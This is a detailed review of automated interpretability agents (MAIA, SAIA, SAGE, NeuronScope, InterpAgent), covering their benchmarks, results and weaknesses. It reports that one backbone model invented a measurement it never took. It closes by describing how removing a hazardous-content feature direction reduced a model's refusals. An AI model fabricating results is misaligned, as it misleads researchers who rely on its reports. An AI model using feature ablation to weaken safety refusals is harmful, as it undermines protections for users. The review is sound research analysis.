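MAIA did better than MILAN on all three networks, but it was well ahead of CLIP-Dissect only on DINO. On ResNet-152 and CLIP, it was about equal to CLIP-Dissect, a one-shot method that takes little compute. MAIA's images activated the neurons in these two networks slightly more, but so did its unrelated images, and the gap between its images and the unrelated ones was a little smaller than CLIP-Dissect's. When Rott Shaham and colleagues normalised each neuron by its 95th-percentile activation, so that neurons with a large range didn't dominate the average, the gap was slightly larger for MAIA.

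Some of the DINO averages also don't match the paper's scores for each layer. Weighting those scores by the number of neurons in each layer gives MAIA's unrelated images an average of about -0.22 instead of the reported 0.54, which would improve MAIA's result. The experts' activating images average about 2.75 instead of 1.97. If the 2.75 figure is right, the experts were well ahead of MAIA on DINO, which weakens the claim that MAIA is often on par with them. However, the experts labelled only a quarter of the neurons, so their averages are noisier.

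The averages also combine layers with very different scores. In an early block of ResNet-152, MAIA's activating images scored 0.78 and its unrelated ones 0.69, so its labels predicted almost nothing. The experts did worse there, with 0.46 for activating images and 0.64 for unrelated ones. Early layers probably detect textures and edges that are hard to describe. Most of MAIA's advantage on DINO came from the ninth layer, where it scored 6.31 and MILAN scored 3.50.

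This scoring method compares labels with one another and doesn't measure how complete they are. If a neuron responds to something that none of the methods noticed, the pool will probably have no caption for it, and no label will score lower for missing it. The images are also synthetic, so a label that predicts activations on DALL-E images could do less well on photographs.

In a separate experiment, crowd workers read a description of a neuron, looked at four sets of ImageNet photographs, and tried to pick the set that strongly activated the neuron. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

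| Subject model | MILAN | MAIA | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 66.0% | 78.5% | 85.5% |
| CLIP | 57.2% | 65.2% | 69.6% |
| DINO | 48.0% | 67.4% | 81.2% |

MAIA's descriptions were more useful than MILAN's but less useful than the experts' on every network. This may be the most relevant of the tests, since it measures whether a description helps a person predict what a neuron will do. But the images came from the same ImageNet validation set that MAIA searches for examples, so it may have already seen some of them.

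### What each tool contributes

Rott Shaham and colleagues also ran MAIA on the neurons the experts had labelled, with some of its tools removed or replaced. The scores are average activations on the images that should activate the neuron.

| Subject model | Dataset images only | Generated images only | DALL-E 3 as image generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 3.53 | 3.56 | 4.64 |
| DINO | 1.48 | 1.98 | 1.88 |
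| CLIP | 2.34 | 3.62 | 4.34 |

"A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent" reports that neither restricted version matched the full system's average accuracy, and that MAIA does best when it starts from dataset images and then tests its ideas on generated ones. Image generation mattered most on CLIP, where the version without it scored far lower. On ResNet-152, the two restricted versions were almost equal.

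Replacing Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 3 gave the highest scores on ResNet-152 and CLIP. Rott Shaham and colleagues take this to mean that MAIA is limited more by the quality of its tools than by its skill in using them. But DALL-E 3 also made the test images, so MAIA may have scored higher because it learned how neurons respond to DALL-E pictures in particular. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

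### Dog breeds and their backgrounds

A description of a neuron is more valuable if somebody can use it to fix something. The first application was to a classifier that had learned to recognise backgrounds instead of dog breeds. It was trained on Spawrious, a dataset of generated images of four breeds (labrador, corgi, bulldog and dachshund) on different backgrounds. Each breed tends to appear with a particular background in the training images, but the pairings change in the test images, so a classifier that relies on the background does well in training and badly on the test.

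Rott Shaham and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the dataset and took the outputs of the 512 neurons in its final layer. They chose the 50 most informative neurons using ℓ1 regularisation, which pushes the weights of less useful neurons to zero. MAIA then investigated each of the 50 to decide whether the neuron was selective, meaning that it responded to one breed on any background, or spurious. The prompt listed the breeds and the backgrounds but not which went together. MAIA judged 22 neurons to be selective, and the researchers trained a logistic regression on only those 22 as the new classifier.

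| Neurons used | Number | Balanced data? | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, original model | 512 | No | 0.731 |
| ℓ1 selection | 50 | No | 0.779 |
| Random choice from the 50 | 22 | No | 0.705 |
| ℓ1 selection | 22 | No | 0.757 |
| MILAN labels | 23 | No | 0.786 |
| One-shot GPT-4V labels | 23 | No | 0.690 |
| MAIA | 22 | No | 0.837 |
| ℓ1 selection, tuned | 147 | Yes | 0.830 |
| ℓ1 selection | 22 | Yes | 0.865 |

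Accuracy rose by 10.6 points over the original model. Nearly half of that gain came from cutting the network to 50 neurons before MAIA did anything, and MAIA's choice of 22 of those neurons added the other 5.8 points. Having fewer neurons doesn't explain those 5.8 points, because a random 22 did worse than all 50, and so did 22 selected using ℓ1 regularisation on the same data.

The last two rows each used a validation set of 320 images in which breeds and backgrounds were balanced, so the background no longer predicted the breed. Without such data, MAIA roughly matched the tuned classifier with 147 neurons but was 2.8 points behind the classifier with 22 neurons chosen on balanced data. Someone who can collect 320 balanced images therefore has a simpler and better option than MAIA.

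The one-shot GPT-4V row is the most relevant to whether experiments help, because this baseline used the same model as MAIA. GPT-4V saw each neuron's top-activating images and labelled them in one pass, and its accuracy was below that of the original network. This is because, if nearly every corgi in the data stands on the same background, the images that most activate a corgi neuron look the same as those that most activate a neuron for that background. MAIA could tell the two apart by making a picture of a corgi somewhere else. Rott Shaham and colleagues observed that MAIA often tested all four breeds in several environments.

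Still, the comparison gave MAIA an advantage beyond its experiments. MAIA had the task of finding spurious neurons, and its prompt defined them. The one-shot models only described the fixed images, and the researchers then kept the neurons whose descriptions mentioned dogs rather than backgrounds. A fairer baseline would have given GPT-4V the same task and definitions along with the fixed images. The dataset also suited MAIA's tools because all the images in it came from an earlier version of Stable Diffusion. If the classifier had been trained on photographs, MAIA's generated dogs would have looked less like the training data.

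### Searching for biases in ImageNet classes

In the second application, MAIA studied the output of a whole classifier, ResNet-152, instead of a hidden neuron. For any image, it could see the probability that the classifier gave to one ImageNet class, such as "labrador retriever". MAIA was prompted to find settings in which this probability dropped although the object was still there, or a type of the object that the classifier preferred.

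MIT CSAIL reports that MAIA found the classifier was likely to misclassify black labradors, which suggests a bias toward yellow ones. For other classes, such as flagpoles, MAIA found that the classifier behaved uniformly across the images. The same program can do both jobs because only the prompt and the object inside `System` change.

Rott Shaham and colleagues call this search for biases exploratory and say that it finds only broad types of failure. They show examples but give no score, so it isn't clear how many of the biases would hold up on a large set of photographs, or how many others MAIA missed. One could easily check the labrador result by comparing the error rates for black and yellow labradors in the validation set.

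### Where MAIA goes wrong

MAIA sometimes settles on an answer too early. When it generates an image that activates the neuron more than any dataset image did, it may assume this image defines what the neuron responds to. In one case it generated one underwater scene that strongly activated the neuron, stopped testing, and gave a label specific to that scene. The error combines confirmation bias with a sample of one, and MAIA's instruction to update hypotheses only after seeing higher activations may encourage it. A later self-reflective agent for vision models tries to catch such mistakes by checking its own conclusions.

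The image tools cause other errors. Instruct-Pix2Pix may fail to remove an object, remove the wrong one, or change much more of the picture than requested. Stable Diffusion has trouble with negative requests, such as a flagpole without a flag, and sometimes gives an attribute to the wrong object. If MAIA asks for a man without a bow tie, gets a man with one, and assumes the image matches its caption, it will misread a high activation as evidence against the bow tie hypothesis. The researchers reduced the problem by telling MAIA to replace things ("replace the bowtie with a plain shirt") instead of removing them, but some errors remained.

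Weaker backbones had more basic problems. Rott Shaham and colleagues tried the open-weight LLaVA-Next and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. Both understood the task and wrote experiments, but they tended to describe the images instead of revising their hypotheses. They also copied examples from the library's documentation, which is why both generated "a dog standing on the grass" regardless of which neuron they were studying. Gemini once reported an activation of 14.21 for a picture of a cat that it had never generated. The smaller Llama-2 model failed in a similar way on FIND. This failure is serious because an invented measurement looks the same as a real one in the final report.

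For these reasons, Rott Shaham and colleagues say that MAIA supplements human oversight but doesn't replace it. They also warn against treating a clean result as proof of safety. If MAIA finds no bias in a classifier, there may be none, or MAIA may not have made an image that would reveal it.

### Later versions and uses

GPT-4V, Stable Diffusion v1.5 and the two alternative backbones are several generations old, so the 2024 results are a poor guide to how well an agent with the same design would do today. OpenMAIA, presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025, runs this kind of agent on open-weight backbones. Better models should reduce some of the 2024 errors, particularly the invented results and the unfaithful edits. They won't by themselves fix the evaluation problems, such as labels that nobody can check and baselines that weren't given the same question.

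The amount of computation MAIA needs has shaped how researchers have used its approach since. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) builds image classifiers that first turn an input into a set of concepts, which are SAE features, and then make a prediction from those concepts alone. Naming a concept with a single CLIP comparison takes little computation but tends to miss where the concept ends. MAIA's method tests those boundaries directly with generated and edited images, but it takes too much computation for a dictionary of thousands of features. *AnyBottle* therefore selects the few dozen features the classifier needs before naming any of them, which makes it practical to use an agent as a first pass.

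They still want a person to check the names. A name can be correct even when the classifier shouldn't rely on the concept, as when a network uses the background to recognise a dog. An agent that only describes the feature would correctly report "snow" but might not notice that snow should be irrelevant.

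## Detecting which visual attributes a model relies on

MAIA's search for biases in ImageNet classes found examples, such as the black labradors, but gave no measure of how often it was right. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAIA (Self-reflective Automated Interpretability Agent), an agent dedicated to this kind of search, and a benchmark to measure how well it does.

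SAIA receives a vision model and a concept, such as "vase". It must find which image attributes, apart from the object itself, raise or lower the model's score for that concept, and describe them in words. For instance, a classifier might recognise vases partly by the flowers in them and do badly on empty ones. Other attributes include the setting, the object's colour, and the apparent gender or age of a person in the picture. SAIA uses only black-box tools, so it can study any model that gives images a score.

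### The two stages

In the hypothesis-testing stage, SAIA works much like MAIA, with similar tools and a newer backbone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The prompt suggests kinds of bias to look for, including lighting, camera angle, settings and demographics. When the backbone is confident of an explanation, it states the explanation in one sentence, which is where MAIA would stop.

SAIA then enters a self-reflection stage, where it uses its conclusion to predict scores on new images. A separate language model instance reads the conclusion and writes ten prompts for images that should score high and ten for images that should score low. All twenty include the target object, but only the ten that should score high include the attribute. Other details vary from image to image. The image generator Flux.1-dev makes the images, and the subject model scores them. If the two groups' average scores are far enough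 apart, SAIA returns its conclusion.

If they are too close, SAIA gives the backbone the twenty images with their prompts and scores, along with ten real photographs that scored highest. The instructions present the failed conclusion as the proposal of "a fellow scientist", which may make the backbone more likely to drop it. The backbone then has to group the high-scoring images regardless of source, look for what they have in common, and write new hypotheses to test.

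SAIA can run this cycle up to ten times, though most runs end after two to four rounds. If no conclusion passes, it returns the one that best matched the model's behaviour. Ten rounds cost about $3, and each takes 10 to 20 minutes.

### From corporate settings to male wearers

A conference poster by Li and colleagues describes one run of SAIA on a model that detects suits. SAIA first looked at the images with the highest scores, then tested whether the model relied on black suits. The three images shown for that test scored 0.75, 0.63 and 0.22. A test of corporate settings gave 0.83, 0.39 and 0.76, and SAIA concluded that the model relied on them.

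The self-check contradicted this. Some suits in corporate settings scored low, and some elsewhere scored high. SAIA went back to the images and ran more experiments, including one on camera angle and one comparing male and female wearers. It then concluded that the model relied on the wearer being a man. In the second self-check, the images that should score high got 0.75, 0.65 and 0.72, and those that should score low got 0.27, 0.19 and 0.17, so SAIA stopped. The benchmark includes a suit detector with this reliance.

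In another run, SAIA first concluded that a teddy bear detector relied on educational settings. But classrooms without people scored only moderately, and images of children interacting with the bear scored highest, so SAIA narrowed its hypothesis to those interactions.

### Models with built-in reliances

The benchmark has 130 models, but Li and colleagues didn't train any of them. Each one is a program that combines two existing detectors. Grounding DINO, which MAIA's synthetic neurons also use, looks for the object. SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, then checks for the attribute, such as a beach in the background. For a person's apparent gender or age, the program uses the face classifier FairFace instead. If *O(x)* is the object detector's score for an image *x*, the output is

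$$C(x) = \begin{cases} \text{a random number from 0 to 0.1} & \text{if the object is absent} \\ O(x) & \text{if the object and the attribute are present} \\ (1-\alpha)\,O(x) & \text{if only the object is present} \end{cases}$$

where α sets the strength of the reliance. Take a bird detector that relies on beaches, with α at 0.9. A bird that would score 0.6 on a beach scores 0.06 in a city. With α at 0.5, it scores 0.3.

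The 18 types of reliance are five colours, two materials, six settings, the object's state (such as an open umbrella or a keyboard in use), and four demographic attributes (female, male, young and old). The demographic models come in two versions, one that follows stereotypes and one that reverses them. For example, one apron detector responds more strongly when the wearer is a woman, and the other when the wearer is a man. The reversed models test whether SAIA finds the reliance or just repeats a familiar association.

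As in FIND, the known answers are only approximate, here because they depend on the attribute detectors. If SigLIP mistakes a lakeside for a beach, the bird detector relies on something slightly different from its official description.

To test a conclusion, Li and colleagues generate ten images that the model should score high if the conclusion is right and ten that it should score low. They apply a threshold to the model's actual scores, and the predictiveness score is the fraction of images whose high or low result matches the prediction. A useless conclusion should get about 0.5. In a separate test, GPT-4 picks which of two descriptions, one from SAIA and one from a baseline, is closer in meaning to the true one.

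### Results by round and against the baselines

The average predictiveness score rose over the rounds of self-reflection for both strong reliances (α = 0.9) and weaker ones (α = 0.5), moving toward the score of the true descriptions. Scores for the weaker reliances fluctuated in early rounds and took longer to level off. SAIA scored lower on the reversed demographic models than on the stereotyped ones, but self-reflection improved its scores on both.

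Li and colleagues compared SAIA with three baselines that don't reflect. The first is a one-shot method in the style of MILAN. The second is a MAIA-style agent with SAIA's tools and backbone, which removes the differences in equipment that complicated MAIA's evaluation. The third runs ten such agents independently and keeps the conclusion with the highest predictiveness score. SAIA beat all three. Its win over the ten agents is the most informative because they also had many attempts. It suggests that seeing which predictions failed helps more than starting again.

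However, the predictiveness score is very similar to the test SAIA uses on itself, so SAIA revises its conclusions until they do well on nearly the same measure. GPT-4's comparison with the true description is more independent, and SAIA's lead was smaller there. On the models with strong reliances, GPT-4 chose SAIA's description 59 to 62 per cent of the time, depending on the baseline. GPT-4 had to pick one even when both were right, which pulls the figure toward 50 per cent, but this is still a modest advantage.

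A clearer difference appeared on ten additional models that each rely on two attributes. Five of them give a full score only when both attributes are present, such as a bench that is wooden and on a beach. The other five need only one of the two.

| Agent | Rule | Found neither | Found one | Found both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIA-style | Both attributes needed | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| SAIA | Both attributes needed | 0 | 1 | 4 |
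| MAIA-style | Either attribute enough | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| SAIA | Either attribute enough | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Self-reflection helped a great deal when the model needed both attributes, though five models are a small sample. It hardly helped when either attribute was enough. Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA stops once it has found one attribute, but this can't be the whole explanation, since it found neither in three of the five cases. It concluded that the bench detector preferred "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings", probably because such benches are often wooden.

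### Reliances in CLIP and YOLOv8

Li and colleagues then ran SAIA on two widely used pretrained models. One was CLIP's vision transformer, where the score is the similarity between an image and a text such as "A picture of a scientist". The other was a version of the object detector YOLOv8 trained for autonomous driving.

SAIA concluded that CLIP recognises teachers by conventional classroom settings and scientists by traditional laboratories. It found that YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks and side-on walking poses to detect pedestrians and favours 45-degree and rear views of bikers. Li and colleagues say nobody had documented these dependencies before.

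SAIA's self-check had used generated images, so Li and colleagues also selected real images with and without each attribute and compared the average scores.

| Model and concept | Generated, with / without | Real, with / without |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| YOLOv8, biker | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
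| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

All five differences go in the same direction on real images as on generated ones, which is good evidence that SAIA wasn't just describing quirks of the image generator. The differences for CLIP shrank, though, and the one for wine glasses almost disappeared. The differences for YOLOv8 grew, but this is hard to interpret because real photographs of pedestrians away from crosswalks may also show them smaller, further away or partly hidden, and any of these could lower a detector's score.

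A model's confirmed reliance on an attribute isn't necessarily a fault. A classroom, for example, is reasonable evidence that the adult in the picture is a teacher. Li and colleagues say SAIA is meant to reveal such dependencies, and they leave users to decide which ones matter.

Researchers can also look for such associations without an agent or an image generator. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a captioning model to describe every image in a real collection and a language model to extract the things mentioned. It then compares how often each thing appears in the images a vision-language model ranks highest for a query with how often it appears in the whole collection. When the researchers searched a set of face photographs for "person" with the model AIMv2, smiling was 12 percentage points more common in the top results than overall. They repeated the search on a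 second set of photographs, and 14 of the 15 associations they could compare went in the same direction. Like any dataset search, this method avoids artificial images but finds only correlations.

### What self-checking can and can't correct

The self-check is good at catching overly broad conclusions. The conclusion "educational settings" failed because some images that should have scored high didn't. The self-check also catches some faults in the tools. In one experiment, Li and colleagues replaced half of the prompts to the image generator with empty text, so it produced unrelated pictures. SAIA detected the problem in 80 per cent of these cases, and usually ignored the bad images or edited a real photograph instead.

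Making the agent look for counterevidence also seems sensible given how language models test ideas unprompted. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) asked 12 models to find a hidden category, such as "animal", from three examples of a narrower one, such as vertebrates. A model that guesses "vertebrate" and tests only vertebrates always gets a yes, so it has to test something else to learn that its guess is too narrow. Models that mostly tested examples fitting their guess tended to succeed less often (a correlation of -0.78 across models).

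In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with hidden rules about numbers. Prompts that encouraged models to consider counterexamples or an opposite rule raised the average success rate from 42 to 56 per cent. According to the detailed results, these averages are for the six models that wrote out long reasoning before answering. For the five that didn't, one of the two prompts lowered the average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model SAIA runs on, also lacks a long-reasoning mode, so it may be safer to build counterexamples into the procedure, as SAIA does, than to ask for them in a prompt.

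But the ten images that should score low help only if some of them show an attribute that the conclusion leaves out. "Corporate settings" failed partly because men often wear suits elsewhere, so some images that should have scored low scored high. Suppose SAIA concludes that a bench detector relies on wood, when either wood or a beach is enough for a high score. The check then uses ten wooden benches, which all score high, and ten other benches, which score low unless one happens to be on a beach. If none is, the conclusion passes although it is only half right. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) reports a related weakness in scores for neuron descriptions. Most of the measures it examined failed at least one of two simple tests, one of which was whether the score drops when a description is too generic.

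Another problem is that similar models write the conclusion and the test. The main text of the SAIA paper names Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model that writes the test prompts, while an appendix names GPT-4o. Either model would write the prompts from the agent's conclusion, and probably shares many of the agent's associations. Its prompts for a scientist in a traditional laboratory are likely to include a white coat and glassware, and its prompts for a scientist elsewhere are likely to leave them out. The conclusion that CLIP relies on the laboratory would then pass the test even if CLIP actually responds to the coat.

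Bias in the image generator can hide a cause in the same way. When SAIA asked for "a person wearing a tie", the generator almost always drew a man. Li and colleagues varied the strength of this bias in tests on a tie detector that relies on the wearer being a man. SAIA found the reliance every time, but needed more rounds when the generator drew mostly men, presumably because it had fewer images of women for comparison.

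The check also can't test an attribute that nobody has proposed. Li and colleagues think the backbone's priors may explain the lower scores on the reversed demographic models. They also found that SAIA's hypotheses varied more than the true descriptions of the 130 models, but a varied list can still omit the correct attribute.

Editing a single picture so that only the coat changes could separate the coat's effect from the laboratory's. SAIA can make such edits while testing hypotheses, but its self-check compares two sets of newly generated pictures, which differ in many other ways.

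## Agents that explain sparse-autoencoder features in language models

SAIA could test a conclusion only as well as its image generator could draw the images the test needed. Testing is easier for agents that study language models, because they write the test inputs themselves and know exactly what is in them. Each test also requires only one short run of the subject model. SAE features are an obvious target for these agents, since one autoencoder can have thousands of features and each needs a label.

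Three systems for explaining sparse-autoencoder features have appeared since late 2025. SAGE (November 2025) looks for what triggers a feature. InterpAgent (May 2026) also searches for features worth explaining, and DAFI (September 2026) explains both what triggers a feature and how it affects the model's output.

### SAGE: four roles and four verdicts

GPT-5 plays all four roles in SAGE (explainer, designer, analyser and reviewer). After each test, it accepts, rejects, refines or "refutes" the hypothesis. Here, "refuting" a hypothesis means keeping it and trying a different test. Han and colleagues assign this decision to the reviewer in one passage and to the analyser in another, but the difference matters little because both are GPT-5.

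There is no fixed numerical rule for choosing between the four verdicts. GPT-5 reads the activations and decides whether they match the prediction.

Neuronpedia labeled one feature in Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, as being about multithreading and locks in code. The agent SAGE found that the feature activated on locking code in Python, C++ and Java, but not on "He turned the lock on the door." According to the final label, the feature does not activate on ordinary uses of "lock".

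SAGE can also accept several hypotheses for one feature. For example, SAGE labeled a feature in Qwen3-4b with both the word "amnesty" and a group of words that includes "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong" but not "Amsterdam" or "hamster". Top-activating examples alone would not have ruled out "hamster".

### Generative and predictive accuracy

Han and colleagues score labels in two ways. Generative accuracy measures whether somebody could use the label to write text that activates the feature. A language model reads only the label and writes *N* sentences. The score is the fraction that succeed:

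$$\mathrm{Gen} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\max_t a_t(s_i) > 0.5\,a_{\max}\right]$$

Here *a_t(s_i)* is the feature's activation on token *t* of sentence *s_i*, and *a_max* is its highest activation among the ten starting texts. A sentence succeeds if the activation on at least one token is more than half of *a_max*.

Predictive accuracy is similar to the simulation score that OpenAI used in 2023. The simulator rates each token of some held-out texts from 0 to 10, and the metric takes the expected rating under the simulator's probabilities for the eleven levels. The final score is the correlation between the expected ratings and the true activations, averaged across the texts.

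Generative and predictive accuracy catch different errors. If a label is too broad, as "negative contractions" was for the "can't" feature, generative accuracy will be low because many of the sentences written from the label won't activate the feature. Generative accuracy can miss a label that is too narrow, since every sentence may activate the feature even though it also responds to other things. Predictive accuracy can expose a narrow label because the held-out texts include some with high, medium and low activations, regardless of the label.

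### SAGE against Neuronpedia's labels

Han and colleagues tested SAGE on three subject models, sampling ten features at random from each of four layers per model, 120 features in all. The baseline was Neuronpedia's one-shot method. GPT-5 wrote both sets of labels, so a difference in backbone can't explain the results. The table averages the published scores over the four layers.

| Subject model | Generative, Neuronpedia | Generative, SAGE | Predictive, Neuronpedia | Predictive, SAGE |
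|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4b | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

SAGE had higher generative accuracy than Neuronpedia in all twelve layers. The largest gap was in layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20B, where SAGE scored 0.67 and Neuronpedia 0.12. With ten features per layer, a single feature can change a layer's score by up to 0.1, so the size of any one gap is uncertain. But the overall gain is unlikely to be due to chance, since SAGE led in every layer.

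The gains in predictive accuracy were much smaller. On Qwen3-4b they were 0.04, 0.02, 0.00 and 0.02 across the four layers.

SAGE's advantage in generative accuracy comes partly from optimising for nearly the same measure. Its loop writes sentences from a hypothesis and keeps the hypothesis if they strongly activate the feature, and the metric repeats nearly the same test with new sentences. Passing this test is still a useful property in a label, but the one-shot labels got no such feedback, and rewarding successful sentences may also make labels too narrow. Han and colleagues conclude that SAGE's labels have greater "causal validity", but judging by the predictive scores, they seem to describe existing text only a little better.

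An ablation suggests that the number of starting hypotheses matters little. Predictive accuracy was 0.648 with five, 0.664 with ten and 0.667 with fifteen. Han and colleagues use ten as the default in the ablation but say their main experiment used four.

### Splitting a neuron into several meanings

SAE features are supposed to have one meaning each, while neurons often have several. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) therefore separates a neuron's meanings before explaining them. One agent reads the neuron's top-activating texts and lists every plausible trigger. A second breaks the list into single conditions, and a third clusters similar conditions. Each cluster gets its own explanation, and a refinement agent improves the wording over several rounds, with access to all earlier versions and their scores.

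NeuronScope found about 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the layer, and about 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Refinement raised the correlation between predicted and true activations by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer tested, for example from 0.452 to 0.550 in layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B. Most of the gain came within five rounds of refinement.

These results come from comparing NeuronScope with a version that has no refinement step. They show that rewording helps, but not that splitting the neuron does, since both versions split it the same way. The counts also depend on the clustering algorithm and may not reflect a real difference between the models. The refinement agent receives a score for each wording, but it doesn't design experiments. Unlike SAGE, it can't write a sentence to find out why a wording failed.

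### InterpAgent: finding features to explain

SAGE must be given a feature to study. Finding the features that respond to Spanish, or to requests for dangerous information, requires searching through thousands of them. InterpAgent, described in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, has one subagent, FeatureFinder, that does this search and another, FeatureExplainer, that labels features.

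FeatureFinder runs groups of prompts, such as 500 in each of several languages, through the subject model and records every feature's activation on every prompt. It rescales the activations, compresses them into fewer dimensions, links each prompt to its 15 nearest neighbours and clusters the resulting graph. It then uses a statistical test to find features that are more active in one group than in the rest, correcting for the large number of tests.

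A feature must pass several thresholds, including a corrected *p*-value below 0.001 and a Cohen's *d* (the difference between the group averages divided by their pooled standard deviation) above 0.3. Many features still pass, and a judge model rejects most of them. FeatureFinder returned 3,394 candidates for the Semitic languages, Arabic and Hebrew, and the judge kept six. For the Germanic languages, the judge kept 30 of 753.

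The clustering step looks less reliable than the rest. With 500 prompts in each of 20 languages, its clusters scored 0.315 for agreement with the true languages on the adjusted Rand index (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.118 for standard k-means. In a second test with 200 prompts in each of 17 languages, the same default settings scored 0.024 and produced 271 clusters. InterpAgent's developers attribute the drop to the smaller dataset. But users who already have labelled groups may not need the clusters, and the developers say FeatureFinder requires such labels.

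A better test of FeatureFinder used a network that other researchers had already analyzed by hand. This was a small transformer trained on Python code with most of its weights forced to zero, which tends to make individual neurons easier to interpret. The manual analysis had identified four neurons involved in closing quoted strings. FeatureFinder found two of them in under two minutes, compared with about a day for a researcher. One of the two it missed responds to both single and double quotes, so that neuron couldn't separate the two groups of prompts. The developers say the search had no task-specific supervision, but they had included single-quoted and double-quoted strings as separate categories, which pointed the search toward the right distinction.

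### How InterpAgent compares labels

FeatureExplainer starts with one or more hypotheses, often a one-shot label. For each hypothesis, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar prompts that shouldn't, and runs them all through the subject model. It then scores the hypothesis on seven metrics.

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Detection F1 | How well a language model can use the label to tell activating texts from others |
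| Fuzzing F1 | How often a language model says that randomly highlighted tokens in an activating text caused the activation |
| Surprisal AUROC | How much better the label fits activating texts than others, as rated by a language model |
| Embedding similarity | The same comparison, using the similarity of text embeddings |
| *p*-value | Whether prompts that should activate the feature do so more than the controls |
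| Cohen's *d* | How large that difference in activation is |
| Judge | A language model's rating of how well the label fits the top-activating examples |

FeatureExplainer ranks the competing labels on each metric and averages each label's seven ranks. Then it writes new hypotheses to address the weakest metrics. It can stop early if the best label no longer changes.

This ranking partly counts the same evidence twice, because the *p*-value and Cohen's *d* come from the same activations. The fuzzing metric may also penalise good labels. If the highlighted tokens are random, they usually won't be the ones that caused the activation, so a model with an accurate label should answer "no". But by the published definition, each "no" lowers the score. Averaging ranks also discards the size of each difference, so a tiny advantage counts as much as a large one.

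### Refined labels and chance

In a test of refinement, InterpAgent's backbone model wrote a one-shot label for each feature and then refined it up to four times. A refined label ranked first for 63.5 per cent of features with GPT-4o mini, 79.2 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.3 per cent with Claude 4 Sonnet.

These figures are weaker evidence for refinement than they seem, because the one-shot label was competing against up to four refined ones. If all five labels were equally good and ranked at random, a refined label would come first 80 per cent of the time. The breakdown by iteration, which gives the percentage of features for which each label ranked first, confirms that there were five candidates.

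| Backbone, layer | Features | One-shot | Refined 1 | Refined 2 | Refined 3 | Refined 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, 17 | 60 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 21.7 | 21.7 | 23.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 17 | 200 | 20.5 | 24.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 13 | 100 | 21.0 | 27.0 | 18.0 | 21.0 | 13.0 |
| GPT-4o mini, 17 | 100 | 34.0 | 6.0 | 18.0 | 19.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4o mini, 13 | 1,500 | 39.1 | 9.1 | 17.6 | 16.2 | 18.1 |

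Gemini's result almost exactly matches chance. Claude's refined labels won for 50 of 60 features, compared with 48 expected by chance. With GPT-4o mini, the one-shot label won about twice as often as expected by chance, so a typical refinement was probably worse than the label it started from.

The 80 per cent figure assumes that each label has an independent chance of winning. Refined labels for the same feature are often similar, so they may tend to win or lose together. If all four refinements were identical, they would win 50 per cent of the time by chance, and the results for Gemini and Claude would then be real improvements. Early stopping would also lower the chance level, because fewer refined labels would compete. The published win rates aren't enough to determine whether the refined labels beat chance.

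The pattern of winning refinements also gives little evidence of steady improvement. With Claude, later refinements won slightly more often, but only by a few features out of 60. With Gemini, the first refinement did best.

A fairer baseline would have the backbone write five one-shot labels and rank them in the same way. That would show whether refinement helps or whether choosing the best of five attempts is enough. It would also cost less. With GPT-4o mini, a one-shot label took one call and $0.0002, and the full loop took 13 calls and $0.0061. The difference is small for a few features but matters for a whole dictionary.

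### Three features that InterpAgent examined

The one-shot label for one feature in layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B was about "knowledge and understanding" in discussions of technology. All four refined labels mentioned informal French, which the one-shot label had missed. The winning label described informal French phrases, particularly in discussions of technology and troubleshooting.

The scores for this feature also show how noisy the tests are. The winning label had a Cohen's *d* of 2.53, meaning its predicted prompts activated the feature far more than the controls did. Another refined label with almost the same wording had a *d* of -0.72, so its prompts activated the feature less than the controls did. The difference probably comes from the particular prompts that FeatureExplainer wrote. The mention of technology may also be left over from the original label, since no published score tests it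 separately.

FeatureExplainer flagged a feature in layer 4 as having several meanings. The top label was "Coding snippets and equations", and the second was about medical research. The refined labels, which combined pharmacology with geometry and in some cases added Spanish word forms, ranked below both. FeatureExplainer applies this flag when at least two labels with different meanings score well and neither beats the other on every metric. This is a sensible alternative to forcing a single label, but the flag doesn't distinguish a feature that has two meanings from one that no label describes well.

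The last case tested a feature's effect on the model. The user asked for a feature related to hazardous content, mentioning explosives, and FeatureFinder compared a small set of prompts about such content with harmless ones. InterpAgent then subtracted the best feature's direction from the activations of instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B. The model became less likely to refuse a safety-sensitive prompt, but it still refused an unrelated illicit request and answered harmless requests normally. The developers withheld the feature's number and the details of the intervention.

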